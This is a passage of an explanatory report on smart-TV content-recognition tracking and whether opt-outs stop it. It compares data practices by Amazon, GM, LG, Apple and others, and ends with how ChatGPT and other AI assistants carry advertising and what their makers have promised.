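The Texas settlements seem to have changed only the paperwork so far. They could change the business if the makers designed the consent question fairly, though the makers have little financial reason to do so. Samsung can count how many Texans agree on the new screen, but the judgment does not require it to give the number to the state or the public.

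## Does opting out stop the collection?

Opting out usually stops the collection, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. On most televisions researchers have tested, the traffic they could identify as ACR stopped when they turned ACR off. The main exceptions come from the Northeastern study, which became public in October 2026. After its researchers opted out, this traffic decreased but did not stop on Samsung's system, continued on Roku's system during Roku's own channel, and did not change on Vizio's. Vizio denies that the traffic was ACR.

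Owners also have to turn off the right setting. Many televisions have separate settings for ACR and personalised advertising, and turning off personalised advertising can leave ACR running.

### Samsung and LG in 2024

Anselmi and colleagues tested a Samsung and an LG set in Britain and in California. They ran all six ways of watching while logged in and logged out, with tracking accepted and refused, for a total of 96 combinations. Each session lasted an hour. Smart plugs switched the televisions on after recording had started, because in the first few seconds after turning on, a set looks up most of the servers it will use.

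To opt out, the researchers had to change 11 settings on the LG set and six on the Samsung. These settings covered viewing information, advertising, recommendations and marketing messages. The researchers still had to accept the terms of service and the privacy policy, because the sets would show very little if they didn't.

With tracking accepted, the British LG set exchanged about 4.8 megabytes an hour with its ACR server during broadcast television and 4.3 megabytes while showing input from an HDMI device. During Netflix or YouTube it exchanged 0.26 megabytes an hour, the same as on the idle home screen. The Samsung server that seemed to receive fingerprints handled 441 kilobytes during broadcast television, 205 during HDMI input and less than 9 during Netflix or YouTube.

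By these totals, the LG set exchanged far more data with its ACR servers than the Samsung set did, about six times as much during broadcast television. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that Samsung sent up to twice as much data, unless most of LG's total was data the servers sent to the TV.

After the researchers opted out of tracking, neither TV contacted any of these servers again. This was true in both countries, for every way of watching, and whether or not anyone was logged in.

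Finding no contact with a server is stronger evidence that collection has stopped than finding a drop in traffic, because a television that never contacts a server can't be sending it fingerprints. An hour's recording would miss data that a set saved and sent overnight, though nothing in the study suggests that either set did this.

### Twelve televisions in 2026

*Watching the Watchers*, by Ilgar Mammadov, Het Rutul Joshi, Daniel Dubois and David Choffnes, examines the same question for most of the American market. The paper is due to appear in the 2027 proceedings of the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium. Ofonagoro (2026) reported its findings on 23 October 2026 in *Smart TV Privacy Settings May Not Stop Tracking Traffic, Researchers Find*.

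According to the overview of *Watching the Watchers*, a control machine fed all 12 televisions the same material through an antenna signal, an HDMI converter or screen mirroring, and the team recorded everything the sets sent and received. The team tested each television in ten viewing situations, with ACR on and with ACR off, which makes 240 combinations. It ran 5,943 experiments, or about 25 per combination if they were spread evenly. Televisions contact servers for many reasons, so repetition makes it less likely that one unusually busy hour distorted the results.

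*Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions* summarises The Verge's 4 November account of the findings. Most of the sets stopped contacting the suspected ACR addresses after the researchers opted out, but Samsung, Roku and Vizio sets kept doing so.

### Which traffic counts as ACR?

Researchers who cannot read a television's traffic must decide which part of it is ACR before they can test whether opting out stops it. The two teams did this differently.

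The 2024 search for servers with "acr" in their names was partly guesswork, because Samsung and LG do not document what the names mean. But public blocklists classed the servers as trackers, and Anselmi and colleagues also checked that the TVs stopped contacting them after an opt-out.

Using the opt-out to check which servers handle ACR makes the result slightly circular. If researchers trust that a server handles ACR partly because contact with it ends after an opt-out, they are bound to find that opting out ends contact with ACR servers. The team saw no new ACR servers after opting out, but it was presumably still looking for names containing "acr", so it would have missed a TV that kept sending viewing data to a server without those letters in its name.

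Côté recorded a Sony television tested at RTINGS contacting Samba TV at addresses such as "fling.cid.samba.tv", where "fling" is presumably left over from when the company was called Flingo. None of the Samba addresses he lists contains "acr", so a search for that term would miss them all. Anselmi and colleagues warned that their method might not work for other makers' televisions.

The Northeastern team instead played controlled content and identified the servers whose behavior changed with what was on the screen. This method can find an ACR server regardless of its name. For example, if a television shows a well-known film and then a test pattern that isn't in any fingerprint library, a server that supplies software updates should behave the same way both times, while one that matches fingerprints might not.

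Searching by response to what is on screen is less likely than searching by name to miss ACR traffic, but more likely to include unrelated traffic. Playback error reports and ad requests, for example, might also change with the content.

Almost all the traffic to the suspected addresses was encrypted, so neither team could read the data to check that it had picked the right addresses. The Northeastern researchers could not confirm that the traffic remaining after opting out was ACR data, or tell whether the companies kept it.

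### Why did Samsung stop in one study and not in the other?

In the 2026 study, traffic from Samsung's system fell after the opt-out but continued while the set showed antenna broadcasts, Samsung's own streaming channels or HDMI input. American Samsung sets send the most ACR data in those situations. Routine maintenance is therefore a less convincing explanation, because a television has no obvious reason to check for updates more often during a broadcast than during Netflix. The traffic could still have been harmless, such as a record of a change of input.

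The difference in method might fully explain the conflicting results. If the remaining traffic went to a server without "acr" in its name, Anselmi and colleagues would not have counted it, and both results could be correct.

The two teams may also have meant different things by opting out. Anselmi and colleagues changed six Samsung settings, including one called "Customization Service". The overview of *Watching the Watchers* mentions only turning ACR on or off. If the later team left the other settings alone, one of them might have kept the television reporting what was on. Researchers could easily test this by changing one setting at a time.

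*Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions* points out that the studies used different models at different times. The earlier paper went to its publisher in May 2024, more than two years before the later one came out, and makers can change a television's software remotely. Location is less likely to explain the difference, since the 2024 team got the same result in Britain and California.

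RTINGS' July 2026 test, in which a Samsung set's regular spikes of traffic disappeared, supports Samsung less than it first seems to. The comparison Côté published was made while the set was playing Netflix, when the Northeastern team also saw almost no ACR traffic. It also shows traffic with a server that Anselmi and colleagues thought was for logging. A television that kept fingerprinting a games console after the opt-out could have passed this test. Côté tried other sources too, and says the traffic on his Samsung, Sony and LG sets "stopped or changed dramatically", but he doesn't say which happened on each set.

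Samsung told The Verge that its televisions stop collecting viewing data as soon as the owner opts out, and that it then deletes the ACR data it already holds. The Northeastern results do not disprove this, but they make it reasonable to ask Samsung what the remaining traffic is, especially since its settlement with Texas bars it from collecting Texans' viewing data without consent. Outsiders cannot check whether Samsung deletes the data.

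### Roku's exception and Vizio's denial

The Roku result is easier to explain, because Roku's policy allows for it. The Northeastern team tested two sets with Roku's system, one made by Roku and one by TCL. On both, ACR still applied to The Roku Channel, Roku's free streaming service, after the team opted out. *Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions* explains that, under Roku's ACR policy, turning off the setting, "Smart TV Experience", does not affect data collected when people stream over the internet. Only the TCL set's menus mention this limitation.

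Roku may learn little extra from the exception, since it runs the channel and can log what people watch there. The missing explanation is a more serious fault, because someone who turns off a feature called Smart TV Experience would reasonably expect it to be off everywhere.

Roku also differs from Samsung in how it treats old data. Under its policy, even after a user opts out, Roku keeps the viewing data it collected while the setting was on and may still share it with other companies.

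Opting out made no difference to the suspected ACR traffic on the Vizio television. After The Verge published its report, a Vizio spokesperson said the traffic was not ACR data but routine operational data, such as diagnostics and performance reports. If the traffic was ACR data, Vizio would have a serious legal problem, because the FTC order still requires the company to get consent before collecting viewing data.

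Vizio's explanation is plausible, since diagnostics would continue whether ACR was on or off. But if ACR was running before the opt-out, the TV must have been sending fingerprints to some server. If the researchers were watching that server, turning ACR off should have reduced the traffic they saw, unless the fingerprints were too small a part of it to notice.

The fingerprints might well have been hidden in the diagnostic traffic, because they would have been small. Vizio took a fingerprint every second from about two dozen blocks of pixels. If each block took three bytes, one for each primary colour, an hour of fingerprints would come to about 260 kilobytes before any overhead. The researchers may also have picked the wrong servers, or ACR may never have started on that set. Côté could not isolate ACR traffic on his Vizio television, so his tests do not help to decide between these explanations.

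The table compares what happened to suspected ACR traffic after an opt-out.

| System | Anselmi and colleagues, 2024 | Côté, July 2026 | *Watching the Watchers*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Stopped | Stopped during Netflix | Fell, but continued with antenna, Samsung's channels and HDMI |
| LG | Stopped | Stopped or changed sharply | Not among the exceptions |
| Roku | Not tested | Could not isolate the traffic | Continued on The Roku Channel |
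| Vizio | Not tested | Could not isolate the traffic | No change |

Côté could clearly identify ACR traffic on only three of the ten televisions he tested, plus a Samsung monitor, so his results are less reassuring than his conclusion that the opt-outs "were not fake". On a TCL set playing Netflix, for example, he saw no clear difference between ACR on and ACR off. The set may have been mixing ACR data with other traffic, or it may have sent no ACR data during Netflix. Either way, the test can't show whether TCL's setting works.

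### Vidaa sets, where outsiders could read the data

The security flaw that exposed more than a million sets running Vidaa, the system on many Hisense televisions, let the Northeastern researchers read the sets' unencrypted ACR messages. Vidaa has since required a login, but *Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions* notes that the messages were still unencrypted on 4 November.

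The flaw also adds a reason to opt out, because it briefly made these records accessible to strangers. Most arguments about ACR concern what the maker and its advertisers do with the data. An owner's main protection was to turn ACR off or disconnect the television.

A month later, software engineer Gabriel Werneck published an examination of one Hisense television, a British model (Markovic, 2026, *Hisense TV keeps tracking what you watch*). He gained full control of the set, so he could study its ACR software from the inside. The software came from Nexxen, an advertising-technology company that sells Vidaa's advertising in North America and has exclusive rights to Vidaa's viewing data.

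The television converted short slices of sound into a code and sent a batch to Nexxen about every 2.7 seconds, together with a fixed device identifier and the name of the app on screen. Nexxen's server replied with the matching title and its genre. The code could not be played back as sound. To check that he had understood the code, Werneck calculated it himself for the soundtrack of an open-source film, and 88% of his results matched the television's.

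Because the software works from the sound output, Werneck expects it to recognise programmes from a console or cable box connected by HDMI too. If so, watching Netflix through a PlayStation might expose a programme that other sets generally ignore when it plays in the Netflix app. But he recorded only a test video playing on the television, so his claim about HDMI is based on his reading of the software. The Northeastern study found ACR traffic over HDMI, which makes it more likely that he is right.

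After Werneck turned off personalised advertising, the TV kept sending fingerprints to Nexxen until he also withdrew his consent to "Enhanced Viewing Service". The ACR program then kept running without sending anything. He warned that an update could turn the sending back on, though he did not report seeing that happen.

Werneck worked alone and examined only one television. But he could see what the software was doing, so his finding about the two settings is firmer than anything researchers can infer from encrypted traffic.

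### Two settings that are easy to confuse

The ACR setting controls whether the television records what is on, while the advertising setting controls whether the company may use a stored profile to choose advertisements. A household that refuses personalised advertising but leaves ACR on may see less targeted commercials, but the maker still collects its viewing records and can use them to measure audiences.

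Conversely, *Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions* notes that personalised advertisements continue on Roku sets after the owner turns off Smart TV Experience. Roku can presumably choose them from other information, such as the apps a household uses. Neither setting necessarily reduces the number of advertisements.

On a Hisense set, "Personalised Ads" is a much clearer name than "Enhanced Viewing Service", which could easily be mistaken for a picture feature. A worried owner would probably turn off the first and assume that was enough. Werneck, who knows far more about software than most owners, said he had made this mistake himself.

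Côté found a related problem on another Vidaa television, which offered a picture mode called "Enhanced (ACR)". According to the prompt, recognising the content would improve picture and sound. That may be true, but the prompt did not make clear whether the company could also use the data for advertising. Someone trying to make a film look better could turn on ACR.

### What the makers say about their defaults

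In answers The Verge published on 11 November 2026, Samsung, LG and Amazon said ACR is off by default, and Roku said the same of Smart TV Experience in the United States. TCL said that ACR belongs to the company behind the operating system or to other software suppliers, and that users choose during setup whether to turn it on. According to *Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions*, Hisense did not respond to five requests, and Panasonic, Sony and Vizio answered none of the questions.

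"Off by default" means only that ACR does not start until someone agrees. ACR could still be running in most homes if Texas is right that the most prominent setup button on Samsung's televisions was "I Agree to all". Anselmi and colleagues, describing the same televisions two years earlier, treated acceptance as the default choice during setup.

Some of the answers conflict with what Côté found four months before. On his Amazon television, the settings "Device Usage Data" and "Collect App and Over-The-Air Data" were both on by default. Amazon may not regard these settings as ACR, may have changed the defaults, or may use different defaults in different countries. Côté's TCL set offered no separate choice about ACR during setup. Owners had to accept a privacy policy that mentioned ACR and then find "Interactive Service" in the menus.

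Roku's answer is difficult to check against Côté's test. He saw no request for permission to use ACR when he set up the Roku television. The first mention he found was in a privacy policy linked from a screen about the voice remote, where he had to tick "I understand" to continue. If Smart TV Experience was off, as Roku says, Roku may not have needed to ask at that point. But an owner who later found it on might not know when they had agreed to it.

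### What refusing costs

Owners who want to opt out must first find the setting. Hisense, TCL, Samsung, Vizio, LG and Sony each use a different name for it, so instructions for one brand are not much help with another. On the Hisense model that Werneck tested, the owner must go through four levels of menus, untick a box and press "Agree" to save the refusal.

Some makers also remove features when owners opt out. On Côté's Vizio television, declining to share "Activity Data" left only the HDMI and coaxial inputs, with no apps. Reversing that choice required a factory reset. The FTC order does not forbid this.

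Sony and TCL sets offered a "basic TV" option with a similar sacrifice. A Hisense set running Google's system had no such option and could not be set up without a Google account. These restrictions might deter more people from refusing than any confusing label would, because someone who has just bought a smart TV probably wants to use its apps.

Some owners use their home network to block a television's tracking servers. This should work where ACR has its own servers, as it seems to on Samsung and LG sets. If a television uses the same servers for ACR and everything else, blocking them may also block updates or break apps.

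Disconnecting the television from the internet is more reliable, because an offline set has no obvious way to send viewing records. Côté found that after the initial setup, every set he tested could work offline as a screen for HDMI devices. He found no simple way to disconnect the Roku set in its menus, so he had to remove the network cable or block the television at the router.

Most people would then need a streaming box, which adds another company that could collect viewing data. Côté's Roku box had much the same setup and privacy terms as the Roku television. Even on Apple's box, Apple's TV app can collect data on what people watch there and in connected apps if they give permission. Keeping the television offline does at least keep anything shown from a laptop or games console on another input out of the viewing log.

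## Have other connected devices gone the same way?

Some have, though few match television exactly. Amazon uses people's requests to its Echo speakers to help choose advertisements. General Motors sold records of how its customers drove, but for pricing insurance rather than advertising. LG's computer monitors brought pop-up advertisements onto people's PCs, but nobody has shown that the pop-ups involved tracking. Apple has largely stayed out of this business, and Amazon lets people pay to avoid advertisements on its Kindle e-readers.

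### Smart speakers

The Echo is a speaker that answers spoken requests through Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Amazon has long sold its devices at around cost, so Echo buyers have generally not paid a full price. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that Amazon's devices business, which also includes the Kindle and Fire TV, lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021.

Outsiders cannot see what Amazon does with a request once it reaches the company's servers. In *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for effects on the advertisements that Echo users see on ordinary websites.

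The researchers set up ten Echos, each with its own Amazon account and IP address. On each of nine, they installed 50 popular Alexa apps, called skills, from a single category such as fashion, dating or pets, and played the skills' sample commands aloud. They installed no skills on the tenth. Before and after speaking to the skills, they also visited 200 websites from browsers logged in to each account. Advertisers on these sites bid for space while the page loads, and the browser can record the bids. Advertisers tend to bid more when they know something useful about a visitor, so higher bids suggest that information from the speaker has reached the advertising system.

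Installing the skills made no clear difference to the bids. After the researchers spoke to the skills, the median bids for the nine accounts were between 1.9 and 5.2 times the median for the unused Echo. The difference was statistically significant for six of the nine.

9to5Mac repeated the study's more dramatic figure, that bids were up to 30 times higher. That figure compares the highest bids for the health and fitness account with the average bid for the unused Echo. Health and fitness was one of the three accounts where the overall difference was not significant, so the figure is a poor guide to what a household's requests are worth.

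Amazon's own records are better evidence, though patchy. The researchers asked the company for the data it held on each account. It listed fashion and beauty as interests for the fashion account, but DIY and tools for the health account, and it returned no interests for six of the nine accounts.

Riddick reported that an Amazon spokesperson called the study's conclusions inaccurate and speculative, and said the company was "not in the business of selling our customers' personal information". The spokesperson also confirmed that if someone asks Alexa to order paper towels or play a song, the record of that purchase or song may inform the ads Amazon shows them. Both statements can be true, because a company with its own advertising business can profit from personal data without selling it.

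The study tested records of which skills people used, and did not find that Amazon used the voice recordings for advertising. Amazon's policies had not clearly explained that it used Echo activity to target advertisements. Amazon added this explanation to its Alexa privacy pages after the researchers published a draft. A customer lawsuit based on the findings followed in June 2022, according to IAPP's *Class-action lawsuit alleges Amazon's Alexa uses voice commands to send targeted ads* (2022).

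In the US government's main case against Alexa, the FTC alleged in 2023 that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them, and that even then it failed to delete all the transcripts. The FTC also alleged that Amazon improved Alexa's speech recognition with recordings it should not have kept. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and to stop using data that customers had asked it to delete. It denied breaking the law and said it did not show children interest-based advertisements in its Amazon Kids service. The case is more comparable to Vizio's retention of viewing records than to its sale of them.

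In March 2025 Amazon withdrew a privacy setting from speakers people already owned. The setting, "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", had let three Echo models process speech on the device, according to The Washington Times (2025). BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* reported Amazon's explanation that its new generative AI features needed the processing power of its servers. Amazon moved the affected owners to a setting under which it deletes each recording after handling the request.

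Removing the privacy setting changed less than the headlines implied. Even with it on, the speaker sent Amazon a text transcript of each request, which is more useful than a recording for working out what someone wants to buy. But people who had chosen one of those models for the setting had no say in losing it.

### Cars

The case of General Motors (GM) is the clearest evidence that paying full price does not protect a buyer. Its customers had spent tens of thousands of dollars on a car, and many then joined Smart Driver, a feature of GM's OnStar connected-car service that the company presented as a way to improve their driving.

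The FTC alleged that GM recorded hard braking, speeding and late-night driving, and logged some cars' precise locations as often as every three seconds. GM sold the data to companies that compiled reports on drivers. Insurers used these reports to set prices or refuse cover. One customer complained to GM, "I pay you, now you're making me pay more to my insurance company."

GM's records also identified people more directly than Vizio's did, because GM allegedly sold names and contact details along with the driving data, according to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026).

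GM's consent process resembled the one on Samsung televisions. Its screen offered safety and diagnostic notifications, and customers who accepted them also had to join Smart Driver, according to the FTC complaint described in The Record's *FTC proposes 5-year ban on GM selling sensitive driver info*. Unlike people working through a television menu, GM customers also faced pressure from car dealers. Smalley (2026), in *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data*, reports allegations that dealership staff earned bonuses for signing people up, and that GM wrongly told more than 370,000 enrolled customers that they were not in the programme. GM had also promised not to share the data with insurers without permission, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM* (2026).

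California's privacy agency began investigating connected cars in 2023, and the *New York Times* exposed the practice in 2024. GM ended Smart Driver less than two months after the newspaper's report, according to Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026).

In January 2026 the FTC finalised an order that bars GM from giving location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years and requires it, for 20 years, to obtain consent. GM agreed to pay California $12.75 million in May and a group of 36 states $220 million in October, while Texas is still suing.

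GM reportedly made about $20 million from the sales. The states say it sold data on nearly 10.3 million drivers, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*, so it earned roughly $2 per driver. The two state settlements cost GM more than eleven times what it made from the data. The larger settlement alone was about $21 per driver, compared with 20 cents per television in the Vizio case.

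A likely reason for the difference is that the states could point to people who had lost money. The FTC never identified a Vizio owner who paid more for anything because of a viewing log, but some GM drivers paid higher insurance premiums. California's investigators found no such increases in their state, even though the same driving records were collected there, probably because Californian law forbids insurers to use driving data to set prices.

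### Computer monitors

LG has advertised through PCs connected to its monitors, even though a basic monitor has no internet connection of its own. In July 2026 Gamers Nexus, the YouTube channel that later investigated LG's televisions, found that connecting certain LG monitors to a Windows computer caused the computer to download an app without the user's permission. The app showed offers for McAfee antivirus software on 31 of 32 consecutive start-ups, according to SC Media's *LG monitors criticized for silently installing McAfee ads via Windows Update* (2026). One of the affected monitors had a recommended price above $1,000, according to Android Authority's *LG monitors are silently installing adware on your Windows PC* (2026).

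The app also had permission to read and change files across the computer. This is alarming in an app that users did not choose to install, but it is not evidence of surveillance. heise online's *LG monitors deploy advertising* points out that the permissions may come from the software framework LG used, and many ordinary programs have them too.

Within days of the publicity, a Microsoft executive announced that LG had agreed to disable the McAfee pop-ups (Simons, 2026, *Microsoft talks LG into removing McAfee adware from its... monitors*). LG also promised to avoid recommending other companies' software in future. But it did not promise to stop installing the app automatically (Killian, 2026, *LG Responds To Gamer Outrage Over Monitor Bloatware Installer*).

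Microsoft had unusual influence because the app reached customers through Windows Update. No outside company has such control over an LG television, since LG supplies both the set and its operating system. Microsoft was hardly vigilant, however. Its own system let the app install automatically, and owners had been reporting the app since at least 2024.

"Smart" monitors, which run apps without a PC, are much closer to televisions. LG's and Samsung's models use the same advertising-supported operating systems as the companies' TVs, according to an Ars Technica article quoted by Bode (2026), in *Monitor Makers Start Pummeling Owners With Annoying Ads, ‘Smart’ Spyware*. Ars Technica had asked both companies whether the monitors use ACR and had not received an answer. In tests at RTINGS, Côté identified ACR traffic from a Samsung monitor, which suggests that at least one model does.

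### Devices that went another way

Apple is the most important counterexample. It says its streaming box does not use ACR, and it makes a good profit on device sales. Its gross margin on products was about 37% in its 2024 financial year, whereas Vizio had been selling televisions at a small loss.

Apple also processes more of each request to Siri, its voice assistant, on the device. According to the blog post *Alexa Removing “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature*, recent iPhones seem to turn spoken requests into text and send Apple only the text. The writer suspected that Apple's HomePod speaker lacks the processing power to do the same.

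But in 2019 the *Guardian* reported that Apple contractors were listening to Siri recordings, some of them made by accident. Apple apologised and stopped keeping recordings unless users opted in. In 2025 it agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over accidental recordings, while denying wrongdoing and saying it had never used Siri data to build marketing profiles.

Apple also earns money from advertising. It sells advertisements in its App Store, and evidence in the US government's antitrust case against Google showed that Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022, mainly to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. Google could afford this because it sells advertisements beside search results. Apple can therefore earn a great deal from advertising without keeping a log of what its customers watch.

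Amazon's Kindle offers buyers a clearer choice. Since 2011 Amazon has sold many Kindles in two versions. The one that shows advertisements on the lock screen usually costs $20 less, and its owners can pay the difference later to remove them. Vizio's profit per television fell by a similar amount, about $28, as its platform grew, but Kindle buyers can see the discount and decline it.

Paying the extra $20 for a Kindle removes the advertisements but doesn't stop the data collection. Both versions normally send Amazon the reader's place in a book so that the book can open at the same page on another device. A manufacturer that sold televisions on the same terms could still run ACR on the more expensive model. Kobo, a rival brand, puts no lock-screen advertisements on any of its e-readers, though like Amazon it can earn money from selling books.

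Monitor makers also differ. Dell told TechSpot that its software for Alienware monitors asks before installing and doesn't advertise other companies' products. Windows can start the installation automatically, as it did with LG's app, but Dell's software has asked for permission since February 2025, well before the LG scandal.

### What separates the two groups?

These cases are few, and they are included because somebody reported them. A carmaker that never sold driving data would not have made the news, and neither would one that sold it without being caught. The cases therefore cannot show how common tracking is, but they are evidence against some simple explanations for it.

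A constant connection and software that can change after sale make tracking possible, but they are not enough to predict which companies will track their users. iPhones and Kindles have both, as do televisions and Echos. Updates do leave buyers less sure of what they are buying, since a company can add tracking later, as Vizio did in 2014, or remove a privacy setting, as Amazon did in 2025.

The thin-margin explanation fits Vizio and the Echo well, and it also fits Apple, which has high margins and has shown restraint. But it cannot explain why GM sold data on expensive cars for $2 a driver, or why LG put antivirus advertisements on a $1,000 monitor. Companies may also do this simply because they can make a little extra money from their customers.

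Competition probably helps when buyers can see the problem. Pop-ups are easy to notice, and people annoyed by LG's could buy a Dell instead. Drivers had a harder time because they could not see their data being sold and because other carmakers collected similar data. Television buyers are in much the same position, since most of the big brands put ACR software in their sets.

Other income seems to affect whether a company stops such a practice more than whether it starts. GM and LG both had large businesses that did not depend on the practices they dropped, so stopping cost them little. By the time Vizio had to defend its platform to investors, the platform made nearly all of the company's gross profit, and Vizio kept selling viewing data after the FTC case, with consent. Amazon has plenty of other income too, but $56 billion of its 2024 revenue came from advertising, so it has good reason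 to keep learning from what people ask their speakers.

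## How do AI assistants carry advertising now, and what have their makers promised?

ChatGPT began showing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026. By late October its maker, OpenAI, was selling them in 89 countries. Microsoft and Google also place advertisements beside AI answers, while Meta uses people's conversations with its assistant to choose the advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. Anthropic has promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of advertising.

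OpenAI set out its advertising plan on 16 January in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). On the same day it brought ChatGPT Go, an $8-a-month subscription, to the United States. The free and Go plans carry advertisements, but the more expensive Plus and Pro plans and business and education accounts do not.

### What a ChatGPT user sees

If someone asks ChatGPT for help choosing a mattress, for example, a labelled advertisement may appear with the answer, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. Advertisements usually appear below the response, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI is also testing picture advertisements that appear while ChatGPT generates an image and disappear when it has finished.

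OpenAI keeps ads out of Temporary Chats and away from conversations about health, mental health or politics. It does not show them to accounts it identifies as children's, based on either the stated age or a prediction from how the person uses ChatGPT. OpenAI now also advertises to people who use ChatGPT without an account. It says those ads are suitable for all audiences, which is a sensible precaution because it has no account from which to judge whether the user is a child.

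For every advertisement in ChatGPT, OpenAI can use the current conversation, the user's general location and their language. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, saved memories and the person's reactions to earlier advertisements. The conversation includes ChatGPT's replies, so these can influence the advertisements. OpenAI says that advertising never affects the replies.

The rule about sensitive topics limits where an advertisement can appear. It does not by itself stop the company from using an old conversation about back pain to help choose the advertisement beside a later question about mattresses.

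When several advertisers want the same space, OpenAI holds an auction. *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, its guide for advertisers, calls this a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and suggests a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click. OpenAI does not give the formula, but such auctions generally multiply each bid by a relevance score. Suppose one mattress company bids $5 and scores 0.4, while another bids $3 and scores 0.8. The second wins by 2.4 to 2.0 and pays $2.50 a click, the bid that would have matched its rival (2.0 divided by 0.8). A less relevant advertiser can still win if it bids enough.

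### Turning it off

ChatGPT has separate settings for personalisation and for advertising itself. Users who turn off "Personalize ads" still see ads, but these are based on the current chat. A second setting, "Past chats and memory", lets users keep some personalisation while withholding their old conversations. They can also delete the history and topics that OpenAI uses for advertising, and OpenAI then removes this data from its servers within 30 days.

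Users on the free plan can remove advertisements without paying by opening the advertising controls in the settings, choosing to change plan, and accepting lower message limits. They may also lose tools such as image generation. Subscribers to the $8 Go plan do not have this option. They can pay more for Plus or return to the free plan.

Personalised advertising is probably on by default in the United States. OpenAI's help page does not state the default, but it explains how to turn personalisation off, and the February announcement described matching advertisements to past chats as the normal method. Help Net Security reported in August that OpenAI would ask people to opt in before personalising anything. The report does not name a country, but it probably describes Europe, where OpenAI launched advertising without personalisation.

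### What advertisers get, and what they send back

OpenAI says advertisers never receive a user's conversations, memories, name, email address or IP address. They see totals for views, clicks, spending and conversions (sales or other actions the advertiser wants). Vizio allegedly gave its data customers far more detail, with a record for each television.

Advertisers learn more when somebody clicks. They can describe the conversations in which they want a group of advertisements to appear and add tracking codes to the links. A mattress company could run one group for people furnishing a first home and, if OpenAI allowed it, another for people asking about back pain, with a different link for each. The company could use the link to infer roughly what a visitor had been discussing, and its website would receive the visitor's IP address as usual. OpenAI would not have handed over either fact,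 so its promise would remain true.

Advertisers also send information to OpenAI. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 31 August 2026) describes the company's Pixel and Conversions API as "important foundations" of its advertising business. A pixel is code on a shop's website that reports what visitors do there, and a conversions API sends similar reports directly from the shop's computers. If the person who asked about mattresses later buys one, OpenAI may be able to link the sale to the advertisement.

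The August post also mentions "custom audiences". On other advertising platforms, this usually means a business supplies a list of its customers and the platform finds them among its users. In February, OpenAI had promised to build "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting". Custom audiences are compatible with that promise only if OpenAI keeps the groups large, and the post gives no minimum size.

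OpenAI also advertises its own products on other companies' sites, and for this it does send identifiers to partners. OpenAI says on its marketing help page that partners can match these identifiers to people's accounts, and that it shares facts such as whether someone has signed up for the free plan. It acknowledges that some US state laws class this as targeted advertising. The opt-out, "Marketing Privacy", is under data controls, so a user who has turned off personalised advertisements in ChatGPT may not have found it.

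### "Last resort"

In a 2024 interview at Harvard Business School, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a "last resort", as Fast Company noted after the launch. But he said he would pursue it if it were the only way to give the whole world access to good AI. OpenAI now defends advertising on much the same grounds, as a way to pay for a better free product.

So the launch was more a change of attitude than a broken promise. It is unclear whether Altman's condition had been met, since OpenAI was already earning a great deal from subscriptions but spending much more.

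OpenAI made firmer commitments in its January principles. CMOtech reported that the company would always offer a way to avoid advertisements, would not design ChatGPT to maximise time spent in it, and would put users' trust before revenue. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) added the terms of the American trial. The table compares these early terms with the position later in the year.

| | Early 2026 | Later in 2026 |
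|---|---|---|
| Audience | Logged-in adults in the United States (February) | Also people without an account, in 89 countries (October) |
| Order of advertisers | Most relevant first (February) | Relevance and bids both count (October) |
| Placement | Labelled and separate from the answer (February) | The same, with a trial during image generation (October) |
| Reports to advertisers | Totals such as views and clicks (February) | Totals, including conversions |
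| Cost of refusing on the free plan | Fewer daily messages (February) | Fewer messages and loss of some tools (October) |
| Effect on answers | None (February) | None, according to OpenAI |
| Way to avoid advertisements | Always available (January) | Available |

The central promises have held, as far as outsiders can tell. Most of the changes widened a trial that OpenAI had said it would expand, so calling them reversals would be unfair. But all of the changes, made over about eight months, gave advertisers more or made refusal less attractive.

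OpenAI has also loosened its rules on who may advertise. In August DeleteMe, which sells privacy services, listed healthcare and financial services among the categories OpenAI prohibited. By October, according to its help page, OpenAI allowed some health and finance advertisers if they met strict criteria. It still barred political advertising.

OpenAI's promise about answers depends on keeping advertisements separate from the language model. Asad Awan, an OpenAI executive, told Search Engine Land that the model receives no information about whether an advertisement is present and cannot discuss one unless the user asks. A user can select "Ask ChatGPT" on an advertisement to pass it to the model. Awan also ranked the company's priorities, with user trust first, then value to users, value to advertisers and finally revenue.

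OpenAI reported in March that advertising had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed the advertisements. The company did not publish the figures, and the trial was then less than seven weeks old. People might take longer than that to notice a change in a product they use every day.

A newer format, advertisements that hold a conversation with the user, could make the separation harder to maintain. In April The Next Web (2026) described work on this format by Smartly, an advertising-technology company. By September OpenAI was testing "business-sponsored agents" with some American advertisers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. According to OpenAI's help page, an advertiser sees the messages a user chooses to send it through an advertisement, but not the rest of the chat. Those messages could still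 reveal much more about the user than a click would.

### How much money is it?

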